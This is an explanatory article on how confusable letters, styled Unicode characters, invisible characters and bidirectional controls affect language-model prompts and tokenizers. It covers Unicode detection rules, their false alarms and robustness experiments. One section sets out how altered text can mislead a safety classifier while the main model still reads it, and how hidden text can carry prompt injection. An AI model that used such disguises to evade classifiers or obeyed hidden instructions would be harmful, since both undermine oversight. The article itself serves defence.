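# Mixed scripts, confusable characters and altered text direction in language-model prompts: effects, detection and false alarms

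## How written characters reach a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, receives text as a sequence of numbers. A keyboard or a web page supplies characters, the computer stores them as bytes, and a program called the tokenizer cuts the stored text into units and gives each unit a number. Separately, a font and a display program turn the same characters into the shapes a person sees on the screen. The displayed text usually matches what the model receives, but not always. A prompt (the text someone gives to a model) can look ordinary and still contain letters from another alphabet, invisible characters, or text in a different order from the one on the screen. This happens by accident, through a foreign keyboard or careless copying, or on purpose, when someone wants to get text past a filter or a human reviewer.

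### Code points, scripts and bytes

Nearly all current software represents text with Unicode, a standard that gives every character a number, called its code point. People write code points in base 16 after "U+". The Latin letter a is U+0061, and the Cyrillic letter а, the first letter of the Russian alphabet, is U+0430. Unicode allows font designers to draw two characters the same way, and in most fonts these two look exactly alike.

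A script is a writing system, such as Latin or Cyrillic, and several languages can share one. English, Turkish and Italian all use the Latin script, and Arabic and Farsi both use the Arabic script. A text can therefore mix languages while using only one script, and a single word can contain characters from more than one script.

A code point is a number, which computers usually store using UTF-8. This method turns each code point into one to four bytes. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, which programmers write as two base-16 digits. Latin a becomes the single byte 61, while Cyrillic а becomes two bytes, D0 B0. The English word "bank" therefore takes up four bytes, 62 61 6E 6B. Replacing its Latin a with the Cyrillic letter increases this to five, 62 D0 B0 6E 6B. The altered word still looks like "bank" on the screen, but a plain search for "bank" will not find it.

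Latin and Cyrillic letters that look the same have separate code points because they behave differently. The Latin capital B and the Cyrillic capital В share a shape, but their lowercase forms are b and в, and a program that had one code point for both capitals could not determine which lowercase letter to produce. Sorting would have the same problem. Older character sets for Russian also kept Latin and Cyrillic letters apart, so merging them would have lost information in every conversion.

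Unicode contains a few real duplicates. For example, the ohm sign and the Greek capital omega have separate code points. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit that maintains the standard, explains that such pairs often arose because the first version incorporated older character sets that overlapped. Cyrillic а is a separate letter that looks like Latin a, not a duplicate of it.

### Normalisation, and what it leaves alone

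The same text can be encoded as different sequences of code points, so software needs a way to convert them to a common form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines two types of equivalence for this purpose. Canonical equivalence holds between sequences that represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike, such as é as one code point and é as a plain e followed by a separate accent. Compatibility equivalence is weaker and holds between forms of the same abstract character that may differ in appearance, such as a digit and the same digit in a circle.

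Normalisation rewrites strings into a standard form so that a byte-by-byte comparison shows whether they are equivalent. NFD decomposes every character as far as its rules allow, then puts accents and other combining marks into a fixed order. NFC does the same, then rejoins letters and marks wherever a combined character exists. NFKC follows the same steps as NFC but also decomposes by the compatibility rules, which removes many differences of style. NFKD is NFKC without the rejoining. The table shows what three of these forms do to five inputs.

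| Input | Code point(s) | UTF-8 bytes | NFC | NFD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin a | U+0061 | 61 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| é as one character | U+00E9 | C3 A9 | unchanged | e + accent | unchanged |
| e + separate accent | U+0065 U+0301 | 65 CC 81 | é as one character | unchanged | é as one character |
| Full-width ａ | U+FF41 | EF BD 81 | unchanged | unchanged | Latin a |
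| Cyrillic а | U+0430 | D0 B0 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

The last two rows matter most for anyone who filters prompts. Full-width letters are wide versions of Latin letters, used beside Chinese and Japanese characters. Unicode records each one as a variant of its plain letter, so NFKC turns full-width ａ into Latin a. Cyrillic а is recorded as a separate letter, so every normalization form leaves it unchanged. Software needs other ways to find it, such as testing for mixed scripts or comparing "skeletons", in which each character is replaced by a single representative of its group of look-alikes.

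NFKC can also change the meaning of text. It turns "m²" into "m2", which is harmless in a search index but can matter in a physics question. The Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text and compares it to converting everything to capitals, which is useful for some purposes and wrong for others. No normalization form changes text that consists only of ASCII characters (the unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation of an English keyboard).

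Joining two strings that are each in normal form can produce a string that is not. This is a smaller problem, but it matters for prompts because applications often assemble them from a template, a user's message and a retrieved document. If one piece ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex, NFC would merge the two characters into "â". A program that normalises each piece before joining them therefore has to check again, but only the few characters around each join.

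### Stored order and displayed order

Computers store text in what Unicode calls logical order, roughly the order in which a person would type it. For English, this is also the order on the screen. Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left, but digits and English words or names within them run from left to right, so a single line can contain both directions.

The Unicode Consortium's (2025) specification of bidirectional text describes how a display program orders characters. Every character has a direction type: strong for letters, weak for characters connected with numbers, and neutral for spaces and much else. The program uses these types to assign each stretch of text a level, even for left-to-right and odd for right-to-left. It then reverses stretches according to their levels when it draws the line, without changing the stored text. In one example, where capitals stand for Arabic letters,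 the computer stores "car is THE CAR in arabic" and the screen shows the middle part as "RAC EHT", which an Arabic reader reads from the right. A tokenizer works on the stored sequence, so the model receives the words in the same order as the reader.

The automatic display order is sometimes wrong, for example with a part number that mixes English, Hebrew letters and digits. For such cases, Unicode has a small set of invisible characters, called bidirectional controls, that let a writer set the direction of a stretch of text. The Unicode Consortium specifies that these controls influence display and that other processes should ignore them. It also advises writers to avoid the two strongest controls, the overrides, wherever possible because of security concerns. But a program ignores the controls only if a programmer has made it do so. Each control has its own code point and bytes, so it reaches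 the tokenizer with the rest of the text unless a program removes it first.

If someone stores the letters of "bank" in reverse order, the model receives k, n, a, b. Arabic in its normal stored order does not have this problem, because its letters are stored in the order they are read, even though each line starts on the right.

### From characters to tokens

A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of numbered tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single characters or single bytes. It divides a text into these tokens and passes their numbers to the model. For each number, the model looks up an embedding, a list of values that it learned in training. The number does not encode the token's spelling. A model learns about the word "bank" largely from the contexts in which that particular token appears in its training text.

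Most vocabularies come from a statistical procedure rather than a dictionary. The most common procedure, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, merges it into a new unit, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. If "a" and "n" often occur together, they become "an", which may later merge with "k" to form "ank" and then with "b" to form "bank". Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. WordPiece chooses merges by how much they raise the probability of the training text. Unigram instead starts with a very large set of candidates and drops those whose removal least reduces that probability.

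In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) give the best public comparison of the results. They trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture and training data sources but a different existing tokenizer for each model. The tokenizers have vocabularies of 259 to more than 256,000 tokens and differ in how they handle characters outside those vocabularies. According to the paper's specifications, eleven have byte fallback, which means their vocabularies include all 256 bytes and they can spell out any character byte by byte. ByT5 works on bytes alone, while TokenMonster skips characters outside its vocabulary. The tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, replaces the whole word containing such a character with a single "unknown" token, so the model never receives the word.

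An emoji of the Japanese flag shows how much can hang on this. Aya's tokenizer has one token for it. Those of GPT-4o and Gemma-2 use two, for the regional letters J and P from which Unicode builds the flag. Llama-3.2 spells it out in bytes, and mBERT gives "unknown". (The paper also reports "unknown" for XGLM, although its own specifications list XGLM among the tokenizers with byte fallback, so its account of individual tokenizers may not be reliable in every detail.)

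Altıntaş and colleagues print the tokens for the Turkish word *saatteki* ("in the hour") and for a common misspelling that replaces the second t with d. Dots mark the token boundaries.

| Tokenizer | saatteki (correct) | saatdeki (one letter changed) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | sa · atte · ki | sa · at · de · ki |
| Llama-3.2 | sa · atte · ki | sa · at · deki |
| mBERT | saat · tek · i | saat · deki |
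| Gemma-2 | sa · atte · ki | saat · de · ki |

In Qwen-3, two other pieces replace "atte", so the one-letter change alters half of what the model receives. A changed letter does not always make the division worse. Gemma-2's tokenizer divides the misspelled word more cleanly than the correct one, keeping *saat* ("hour") in one piece. mBERT's tokenizer turns the correct Turkish *ineğin* ("of the cow") into "unknown" but splits the incorrect *inekin* into two usable pieces.

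The loss is easier to see with common English words, because they start as a single token. When the last two letters of "doctor" are swapped, Llama-3.2 gets "do", "ct" and "ro" instead of one token. A changed letter can also cause errors without splitting the word, by producing the token for a different word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of the fourteen models answered incorrectly, although each word has its own token.

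These examples all use the Latin script, but the same mechanism applies across scripts. Replacing the Latin a in "bank" with a Cyrillic а changes the bytes from 62 61 6E 6B to 62 D0 B0 6E 6B, so the token for "bank" no longer matches. The tokenizer has to build the word from smaller pieces, probably one token each for b, Cyrillic а and nk. The Cyrillic token probably appeared in the model's training data mostly in Russian and neighbouring languages. Whether the model still recovers the word depends on the rest of the sentence and on its training. In the *TokSuite* tests, confusable letters reduced accuracy far less than styled ones.

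ByT5 is an exception because it has no merges to disturb, so substituting a letter changes only that letter's bytes. However, it produces longer sequences, averaging 4.40 tokens per English word, compared with 1.14 to 1.75 for the other thirteen tokenizers.

Unicode normalisation would remove some of these differences, but ten of the fourteen tokenizers do not apply it. A vocabulary can therefore hold two tokens that both look like é. Qwen-3 and Aya apply NFC, TokenMonster applies NFD, and only XGLM applies NFKC. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen, but eleven tokenizers turn them into tokens and ByT5 keeps their three bytes. Only mBERT and XGLM remove them or replace them with something standard.

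### Look-alike domain names

Look-alike letters were used to deceive people before language models existed, and they first became a security problem in web addresses. Domain names long used only unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so forgers could do little more than make swaps such as the digit 0 for the letter O. Internationalised domain names later allowed thousands of characters. In December 2001, Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher, of the Technion in Israel, described what they called the homograph attack and demonstrated it by registering a version of microsoft.com that contained Cyrillic letters. In February 2005, 3ric Johanson showed at the hacker conference ShmooCon that a link that seemed to lead to PayPal, but had a Cyrillic а for its first a, would take users of popular browsers to a different site. Registries and browser makers responded with rules on which names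 to accept and how to display them. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), which grew out of this kind of problem, notes that people often cannot distinguish different character sequences, although machines can do so easily.

### Three readers of one prompt

A web address has to match exactly, so a name with one Cyrillic letter is a different name. A language model doesn't need an exact match, and may process the altered word as the ordinary one, as something else, or as nothing meaningful. Many systems also put a safety classifier in front of the model, a separate and often smaller model that labels a prompt as harmful or acceptable. A user or document reviewer sees shapes in displayed order, while the classifier and the main model process tokens. The two models are trained separately, and their tokenizers may be quite different. If a program normalises the text only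 for the classifier, the two models also start from different characters.

The first of three possible failures is that the model misreads the prompt. If a letter or two in an ordinary question comes from the wrong keyboard, the answer can be worse. This can happen without an attacker, and because the cause is often a keyboard or a copied document, it mostly affects honest users.

The second failure occurs when altered text misleads the classifier but the model can still interpret it. The classifier passes a harmful request as harmless, and the model answers it. An attacker gains nothing if the change makes the text unreadable to both, or if both can still interpret it. A score for either one alone is therefore weak evidence of the risk; measuring it requires testing both on the same altered text and comparing the results.

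The third failure can occur without any machine misreading the text. A document contains invisible characters that a human reviewer misses but the model processes. If the hidden text contains instructions, this is a form of prompt injection, the placing of text in a model's input so that the model follows it instead of its user or operator. Better accuracy does not help and may well hurt, because a model that reads hidden text more reliably will also be better at following it. The defence has to show the hidden text to the reviewer or remove it before it reaches the model.

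## What the Unicode rules can and cannot detect

*Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Unicode Technical Standard #39) sets out rules for finding altered text in domain names, usernames and program code, and these rules are the natural place to start for prompts. The Unicode Consortium wrote the newest version, 18.0.0, dated 27 August 2026, for Unicode 18.0, which came out on 16 September. ICU, a library that many programs use to run the standard's tests, has since moved to Unicode 18, according to the Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026).

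Some of the tests check only which scripts a string's characters belong to, and others compare the characters' shapes. Both kinds of result depend only on the string and on Unicode's published data, so one can prove, without running anything, that a test will flag or pass a whole class of altered words.

### Testing for mixed scripts

Unicode lists the scripts that use each character and calls this list the character's script extensions. Latin a has one entry, Latin. The Japanese sign 〆 has three: Han (Chinese characters) and the two Japanese syllable scripts, Hiragana and Katakana. Digits, spaces and most punctuation have the value Common because they don't belong to any single script. Accents that can be added to letters of many scripts have the value Inherited.

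The mixed-script test has three steps.

1. Build an augmented script set for each character. This is its list of scripts plus entries for writing systems that combine several scripts. A Han character gains Japanese, Korean, Han with Bopomofo (phonetic signs for Chinese) and Traditional Han with Latin. Hiragana and Katakana gain Japanese, Hangul (the Korean alphabet) gains Korean, Bopomofo gains Han with Bopomofo, and Latin gains Traditional Han with Latin. Common and Inherited characters get the set of all scripts.
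2. Find the entries that appear in every character's set. This intersection is the resolved script set of the string.
3. If the resolved script set is empty, the string is mixed-script. Otherwise it is single-script.

A string is "single-script" if at least one script or writing system covers all of it. More than one may do so, and the Unicode Consortium admits that the name is slightly misleading.

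The standard includes worked examples that all look like the word "Circle". Some use mathematical letters, which are copies of the ordinary alphabet in bold, sans-serif and other styles for use in formulas.

| Spelling of "Circle" | Resolved script set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Six Latin letters | Latin; Traditional Han with Latin | single-script |
| Six Cyrillic look-alikes | Cyrillic | single-script |
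| Three Cyrillic and three Latin letters | empty | mixed-script |
| Latin letters, with the digit 1 for l | Latin; Traditional Han with Latin | single-script |
| Latin C, then five mathematical letters | Latin; Traditional Han with Latin | single-script |
| Six mathematical letters | all scripts | single-script |

So the test flags one of the five disguises and passes the other four.

The augmented sets are mainly for East Asian text. The Japanese word for an eraser, 消しゴム, has one Han character, one Hiragana and two Katakana. Step 1 adds Japanese to all four characters' sets, which would otherwise have no script in common, so the resolved script set is Japanese and the word passes. Ordinary Japanese sentences pass for the same reason.

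Version 18.0.0 of the Unicode Consortium's rules (2026) adds a new entry, Traditional Han with Latin. The Chinese word for a T-shirt, T恤, consists of a Latin letter and a Han character. Under the 2025 rules, the script sets of these two characters have no entry in common, so the word is mixed-script. Under the 2026 rules, both sets contain Traditional Han with Latin, so the word is single-script. The Japanese equivalent, Tシャツ, is still mixed-script because Katakana does not gain the new entry. A library update can therefore change how a filter treats ordinary Chinese text, even if the filter's own code stays the same.

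### What a script test can never flag

The passes in the "Circle" table follow from the definitions and hold for any word.

If every letter of a word is Cyrillic, each letter's set contains Cyrillic, so the intersection of the sets is not empty and the word passes the test. It passes even if it looks exactly like an English word, because the test doesn't compare shapes. The test has no adjustable sensitivity, so it can't be tuned to catch such words.

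Adding Common characters to a single-script string cannot make its resolved script set empty, so the string still passes the test. A Common character's set contains all scripts, and intersecting it with the string's set leaves the string's set unchanged. Replacing a letter with a Common character also passes, because it removes one constraint and adds none. Mathematical letters and digits used in place of ordinary letters therefore pass, as do most invisible characters, which are Common or Inherited.

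### Restriction levels and identifier profiles

A yes-or-no answer to whether text mixes scripts is too coarse for many uses. A site that accepts Japanese usernames will probably want to allow Latin letters next to Japanese ones, but not Latin next to Cyrillic. The Unicode Consortium therefore defines six restriction levels, each more permissive than the one before.

| Level | What a string may contain |
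|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | only ASCII characters |
| 2. Single Script | characters that the mixed-script test passes |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | also Latin together with Japanese, with Korean, or with Han and Bopomofo |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | also Latin with one other script in widespread everyday use, except Cyrillic and Greek |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | any mixture of scripts, if every character is in the identifier profile |
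| 6. Unrestricted | anything |

An identifier profile is a list of characters that an application accepts in names. To find a string's level, a program first returns Unrestricted if any character is missing from the profile. If all the characters are ASCII, it returns ASCII-Only. If the resolved script set is not empty, it returns Single Script. Otherwise, the program sets aside the characters whose script sets contain Latin and examines the rest. It returns Highly Restrictive if Japanese, Korean or Han with Bopomofo covers them, and Moderately Restrictive if they share a widely used script other than Cyrillic or Greek. Otherwise, it returns Minimally Restrictive.

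The half-Cyrillic "Circle" is at level 5 because three Cyrillic letters remain after the Latin ones are set aside. A word that mixed Latin and Arabic would be at level 4. The rules are presumably stricter about Cyrillic and Greek because so many of their letters look like Latin ones.

The level a string receives depends heavily on the profile. The standard's own General Security Profile excludes characters that can't occur in NFKC text, including all the mathematical letters. It also excludes invisible characters, including two joining characters needed for Persian and Sinhala spelling. "Circle" in mathematical letters is therefore at level 2 if a program uses no profile and at level 6 if it uses the general one. The profile check runs before the script test and detects the styled letters, which the script test alone would miss.

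The general profile excludes spaces because they are not identifier characters, so any prompt that contains a space is classified as Unrestricted. To use the profile on a prompt, a program must first split the text into words and remove the punctuation.

The standard has two smaller checks that need no profile. The first detects strings that mix digits from different number systems. The Bengali digit four, for example, resembles an 8. The program replaces each digit with the zero of its own system and checks whether the string then contains more than one kind of zero. The second check detects unlikely accents, such as the same combining mark twice in a row or more than four marks on one letter.

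### Comparing shapes with a skeleton

A program needs information about shapes to find look-alikes that share a script. The Consortium supplies it in a data file, confusables.txt, which assigns each listed character a representative, called its prototype. Cyrillic с has the Latin c as its prototype. A prototype can be longer than one character. For example, the prototype of œ is o followed by e. A character that the file does not list is its own prototype.

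A program turns a string into its skeleton in four steps.

1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from their accents.
2. Remove the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable by default, which covers most invisible ones.
3. Replace every character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if and only if their skeletons are equal. If "paypal" is written with a Cyrillic а in place of each Latin a, steps 1 and 2 change nothing, and step 3 replaces both Cyrillic letters with Latin ones. The result is "paypal", which is also the skeleton of the real name. "Circ1e" and "Circle" also match because the digit 1 has the prototype l, although both strings pass the script test.

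Step 2 is easy to overlook. A program that follows all four steps removes a zero-width space inside "admin" before the lookup, so the result has the same skeleton as plain "admin". *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, by the independent developer paultendo, lists this example as a case that a confusables table misses, which is true of programs that only look up one character at a time.

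A match is only evidence, and sometimes weak evidence, that two strings look alike. The table gives m the prototype "rn", so "modem" and "modern", both ordinary English words in plain ASCII, have the same skeleton, "rnodern". According to paultendo's *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, the chat server Ergo, which uses skeletons to stop people imitating each other's nicknames, leaves out the entry for m to reduce false matches.

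Equality also makes matching transitive, so if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z, even when X and Z don't look much alike. The Turkish dotless ı matches the ordinary i because the two look the same under an acute accent. The Unicode Consortium considered measuring how similar two shapes are, but kept the simpler method because measuring similarity would need much more computing and better data. It accepts that the test is sometimes too inclusive.

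The table has gaps as well. Each entry starts from a single character, so it can't cover two different sequences that merely look the same as wholes. In Tamil, two distinct letters can each begin the word *shri*, and on some common systems the resulting words look identical. (paultendo gives "rn" for m as another pair outside the table's scope, but the entry for m covers exactly that pair.)

### When the display order differs

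The four steps compare characters in stored order, which can differ from the displayed order if the text contains Arabic or Hebrew. The standard therefore also defines a bidirectional skeleton, which depends on the line's overall direction. To compute it, a program puts the characters in display order, moves accents back after their letters, replaces brackets and similar signs with their mirror images wherever the display would mirror them, and then applies the four steps.

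In the Consortium's example, one string contains a Latin A, the digit 1, a less-than sign and the Hebrew letter shin with a dot. The other contains a Greek capital alpha, shin with a slightly different dot, a greater-than sign and the digit 1. In a left-to-right line, everything after the alpha runs from right to left, so the digit ends up next to the alpha and the greater-than sign appears as a less-than sign. Both strings look like "A1<" followed by a dotted shin, and they have the same skeleton. In a right-to-left line, they look different and have different skeletons. If the direction is unknown, the standard defaults to left to right.

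The full procedure is slow, so the Consortium allows a shortcut for left-to-right lines. Software can skip the reordering if no character belongs to a right-to-left script. The standard doesn't warn that an override, one of the invisible bidirectional controls, can make a display program draw Latin letters in reverse. The shortcut then gives a skeleton in stored order, while the full procedure gives one in displayed order. It's safer to check for these controls before taking the shortcut. Some software has no bidirectional step. RubyDoc.info's documentation for the Ruby library *Unicode::Confusable* lists it as unsupported.

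The Unicode rules cannot detect a word stored with its letters in reverse order. For example, "bank" becomes "knab", which is plain ASCII, runs left to right and has the skeleton "knab". It passes every test in the standard because all its characters are ordinary and a person can see that the word is strange.

### Three classes of confusables

The Unicode Consortium combines the two kinds of test to sort confusable pairs.

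- Single-script confusables have resolved script sets with at least one entry in common. The Croatian word *ljeto* ("summer") is an example, because Unicode has a single character for "lj" as well as the separate letters.
- Mixed-script confusables have nothing in common in their resolved script sets. The Latin "paypal" and the version with two Cyrillic letters belong here, since the resolved script set of the altered word is empty.
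- Whole-script confusables are mixed-script confusables in which each string is single-script. "Scope" in Latin letters and its double in Cyrillic letters are such a pair.

Under these definitions, "Circle" in mathematical letters is a single-script confusable of the plain word, because its resolved script set contains all scripts and so shares Latin with the original. "Modem" and "modern" are also single-script confusables. A filter that reports only mixed-script confusables would miss all the styled letters, while one that also reports single-script confusables would have to avoid false alarms on ordinary words like "modem".

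Whole-script confusables are hard to detect because each string is valid on its own. The Consortium suggests using context. Latin "circle" is appropriate in circle.com and its Cyrillic lookalike under .рф, Russia's Cyrillic top-level domain, but a browser might warn about the Cyrillic word under .com. A prompt has no domain ending, but the language of the surrounding words could provide similar context.

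The table below applies the definitions to one English word. "Match" means the altered word has the same skeleton as the plain one.

| Alteration | Mixed-script test | General profile | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some letters Cyrillic | flags | passes | match |
| All letters Cyrillic | passes | passes | match |
| Mathematical letters | passes | flags | match |
| Zero-width space inside the word | passes | flags | match |
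| Digit 1 for l | passes | passes | match |
| Letters stored in reverse | passes | passes | no match |

The skeleton column looks far better than the other two, but a skeleton needs a second string to compare with, which prompts usually lack. The script test and the profile need only the suspect word. A website has a list of existing usernames and a browser has a list of popular domains, but someone screening prompts has to supply a list of words worth protecting and compute their skeletons too. A filter that searches skeletons for the unconverted word "modern" will never find it, because the skeleton of "modern" is "rnodern".

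### Why a skeleton must never replace the text

Using the confusables table to convert a whole prompt to its skeleton before passing it to the model would damage the text. The Unicode Consortium says that the mappings should "definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", and the damage would be worse for prompts than for identifiers.

The digit 1 becomes l, the digit 0 becomes O and m becomes rn, so "10 mg" turns into "lO rng". In a medical question, this would remove the dose and leave no sign that there had been one. The same replacements would corrupt prices, dates, program code and every English word containing an m. Because a tokenizer is unlikely to treat "rnodern" as "modern", cleaning text this way would produce the kind of broken-up words it was meant to repair.

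The results are even worse for Russian. In *дорога* ("road"), the letters о, р, г and а have Latin prototypes, but д doesn't look like any Latin letter, so the "cleaned" word is a Cyrillic д followed by five Latin letters. A mixed-script test would flag this version even though it would pass the original.

So a program should keep the original text and use its skeleton only as a temporary search key. Storing skeletons is unwise because the Unicode Consortium changes the confusables table between versions, and old skeletons may not match new ones.

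### Where the confusables table and NFKC disagree

NFKC also turns unusual characters into plain ones, but it replaces a styled character with the letter or digit it stands for, while the confusables table replaces it with whatever it looks like. The result is usually the same, but paultendo compared the Unicode 16.0 data in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* and found 31 characters that the two convert differently. They are the long s of old printing (ſ), sixteen forms of the capital I, and seven styled forms each of the digits 0 and 1.

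At first, paultendo described these entries in the confusables table as wrong. He withdrew this in his later article because the table records visual similarity, and a bold I does look like an l in many fonts. He also noticed that the plain digits 0 and 1 have their own entries, which removes most of the disagreement. The accompanying table shows what happens if a program applies NFKC first and then the confusables table.

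| Character | NFKC only | Confusables table only | NFKC, then confusables table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s | s | f | s |
| Mathematical bold I | I | l | l |
| Mathematical bold 0 | 0 | O | O |
| Mathematical bold 1 | 1 | l | l |

The last two columns differ only for the long s. The plain capital I also has an entry, which maps it to l, so applying NFKC first does not change the result for the other thirty characters. But many programs convert text to lower case between the two steps. A bold I then becomes I, then i, and the entry for I no longer applies. Ergo avoids this by computing the skeleton before changing the case.

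Either order can miss a match when the text contains a long s. Applying NFKC first turns "ſteve" into "steve", which matches the real name, while the skeleton alone turns it into "fteve", which matches nothing. But if someone uses the long s in place of an f, NFKC turns it into an s and the match with the intended word is lost. Running both versions of the test and accepting a match from either would cover both cases.

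Few programs combine the two methods. paultendo surveyed twelve systems that check names, including Chromium's domain-name checker and the Rust compiler. Five of them use NFD, one uses NFC, four do no normalisation, and two keep normalisation and the look-alike check as separate stages. None applies NFKC just before looking characters up in the table. He reported the conflicts to the Unicode Consortium, and version 18.0.0 of the standard still has no rule on how to combine the two methods.

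NFKC also makes part of the table unnecessary. By his count, it already handles 766 of the roughly 1,400 entries that map a single character to a Latin letter or digit. Excluding the 31 conflicts, that leaves 605, to which he added eight look-alikes he thought the table lacked. Most of the remaining entries concern characters like Cyrillic а.

### From names to prompts

The standard covers only identifiers, which are strings that name one particular thing, such as an account, a website or a variable in a program. Identifiers are short, and if a registry rejects one, the person who wanted it can choose another. A prompt can be any length and use any language or several, and a user whose prompt is rejected has no substitute for it. The Unicode Consortium says explicitly that excluding characters from identifiers has no bearing on their use in general text.

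The standard's rules for email addresses treat identifiers and free text differently. In `"Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>`, the part before the @ is an identifier. It must be in NFKC, meet a chosen restriction level and use only one number system. The display name in quotation marks is closer to free text. It must be in NFC and may not stack too many accents or contain the bidirectional controls that could reorder text outside the quotation marks, but it may mix scripts and include emoji. Of all the rules in the standard, the display-name rules are the closest to what one could apply to a prompt, and they do not include the mixed-script test.

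Suppose someone writes, "The Russian word for house is дом." The spaces and the full stop are Common and have no effect. The English letters' script sets contain Latin and "Traditional Han with Latin", and the Russian letters' sets contain only Cyrillic. These sets share no entry, so the resolved script set of the whole sentence is empty and the test flags it. If a program tests each word separately, it flags nothing, because the six words in Latin script and the one in Cyrillic are each single-script.

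Testing each word separately removes this false alarm and still catches words with only some of their letters replaced, but it can't catch a word with all of its letters replaced.

| Text | Whole-prompt test | Word-by-word test |
|---|---|---|
| English sentence with the Russian word дом | flags | passes |
| English sentence with "scope" in Cyrillic letters | flags | passes |
| English sentence with a half-Cyrillic "paypal" | flags | flags |
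| Japanese sentence in three scripts | passes | passes |

The first two rows are the same, although one is a harmless language question and the other contains a disguised word. No script test can tell them apart at either scale, because both consist of Latin words and one Cyrillic word. A program has to check the letter shapes, which show that the Cyrillic "scope" has a Latin lookalike and that *дом*, because of its first letter, does not. Even this check isn't conclusive, because *сор*, an ordinary Russian word for litter, looks exactly like the English "cop". The Consortium warns that searching for whole-script confusables will flag many legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings.

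Word-by-word testing also requires a decision about where words end. The standard's examples of mixed names include "Ωmega" and "Toys-Я-Us". A program that splits words at hyphens would pass "Toys-Я-Us", because each of its three pieces uses a single script, but "Ωmega" fails either way. Japanese has no spaces between words, so a product name in Latin letters often appears directly next to Hiragana, and the two together count as one mixed-script word. Accepting everything up to level 3, Highly Restrictive, solves this for Japanese and still flags Latin with Cyrillic. Level 4 would also allow Latin next to Arabic, Hebrew or Hindi letters without a space.

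### What only measurement can settle

The results about script sets follow from the definitions, so experiments aren't needed to confirm them and can't overturn them. For example, the mixed-script test passes any all-Cyrillic word, and a program that flags such a word as mixed-script has a bug or follows a different rule. Defenders can use these results to rule out methods before spending money on testing them.

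Comparing skeletons is less reliable. Software can calculate whether two strings have the same skeleton, but whether they look alike depends on the font and the reader. The Unicode Consortium built its table of confusable characters from volunteers' lists and from programs that searched fonts for identical shapes, then removed pairs that were always distinct at common sizes. The characters in a listed pair therefore look alike in some fonts to some readers, but not necessarily in every font or to everyone. The Consortium concentrated on characters that identifiers may contain, and says that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia still need special attention.

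The security company Whisper took candidate pairs from the Unicode 16.0 table of confusable characters and drew them with the fonts and display software of three browser setups. It found 2,402 pairs that were confusable in at least one setup, but only 400 of them, about one in six, were confusable in all three. Whether a reviewer can spot an altered letter may therefore depend on the computer they use. Whisper compared the characters at the size used in a browser's address bar, and they may be easier or harder to tell apart in a chat window.

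The definition of a test does not give its error rate on real input, which depends on how often honest people write mixed text. paultendo's collection of 140 labelled identifiers is a reasonable start for comparing detectors, but 120 of them are hostile and only 20 harmless. Even if a detector flagged none of the 20 harmless identifiers, and these were a random sample of ordinary names, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The share of flagged items that are hostile would be high on this collection but could be low on ordinary traffic, where hostile input is rare.

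The rules also don't account for how a language model processes text. The mixed-script test flags a word with a few Cyrillic letters but passes one written in mathematical letters, even though styled letters did more harm to the fourteen models in the *TokSuite* tests.

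## Experiments with confusable and styled letters

Researchers ask a model the same question in ordinary and in altered characters and compare the answers, since the Unicode rules can't predict whether the model will still answer correctly. The *TokSuite* experiments are the best controlled of this kind, because their fourteen models differ only in their tokenizers and started training from the same parameter values.

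### The questions and the score

Altıntaş and colleagues built the test around 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is or how many months are in a year. They picked questions that almost all of the models answered correctly in their ordinary form. Native speakers translated the questions into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish and wrote altered versions that imitate real input, such as text typed with the wrong keyboard, copied text or decorative lettering. With some additional arithmetic and science questions, the test has about 5,000 items.

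A program selects each answer, rather than the model writing one. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four choices as a continuation of the question, corrects for the choice's length in bytes, and takes the highest-scoring choice as the model's answer. Most items alter only the question and leave the choices in ordinary characters.

The result is a relative accuracy drop:

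(clean accuracy − altered accuracy) / clean accuracy

Suppose a model answers 38 of 40 ordinary questions correctly but only 19 of the 40 altered ones. Its accuracies are 0.95 and 0.475, so the drop is (0.95 − 0.475) / 0.95 = 0.5. A negative drop means the model did better on the altered questions.

A model that guesses among four choices gets about a quarter of the answers right. If its clean accuracy was 0.95, falling to the level of guessing is a relative drop of 0.74, not 1. A relative drop of 0.6 leaves an accuracy of 0.38, which is only about 0.13 above guessing.

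The measure also makes weak models look more robust, because their accuracy has less room to fall. Altıntaş and colleagues tested twenty released models for comparison, and the smallest average drop, 0.09, was for a small XGLM model whose clean accuracy averages only 0.50.

The samples are also small. The English part has 1,180 items for 42 kinds of alteration, or about 28 per kind, so one question can change a score by about 0.04. Differences of a few hundredths between two tokenizers on one alteration therefore mean little. Averages over several styles or all fourteen models are more reliable.

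### Styled letters

Styled letters hurt thirteen of the fourteen models more than almost anything else in the benchmark. Averaged over six styles, the drop was 0.09 for the model with the XGLM tokenizer and between 0.58 and 0.67 for the other thirteen. (The paper's summary table gives 0.11 and 0.51 to 0.61, probably because it covers a wider set of items.) The last column below gives the mean drop across those thirteen models for each style.

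| Style | XGLM tokenizer | Other thirteen, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Decorative | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Full-width | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Script (handwriting) | 0.02 | 0.64 |
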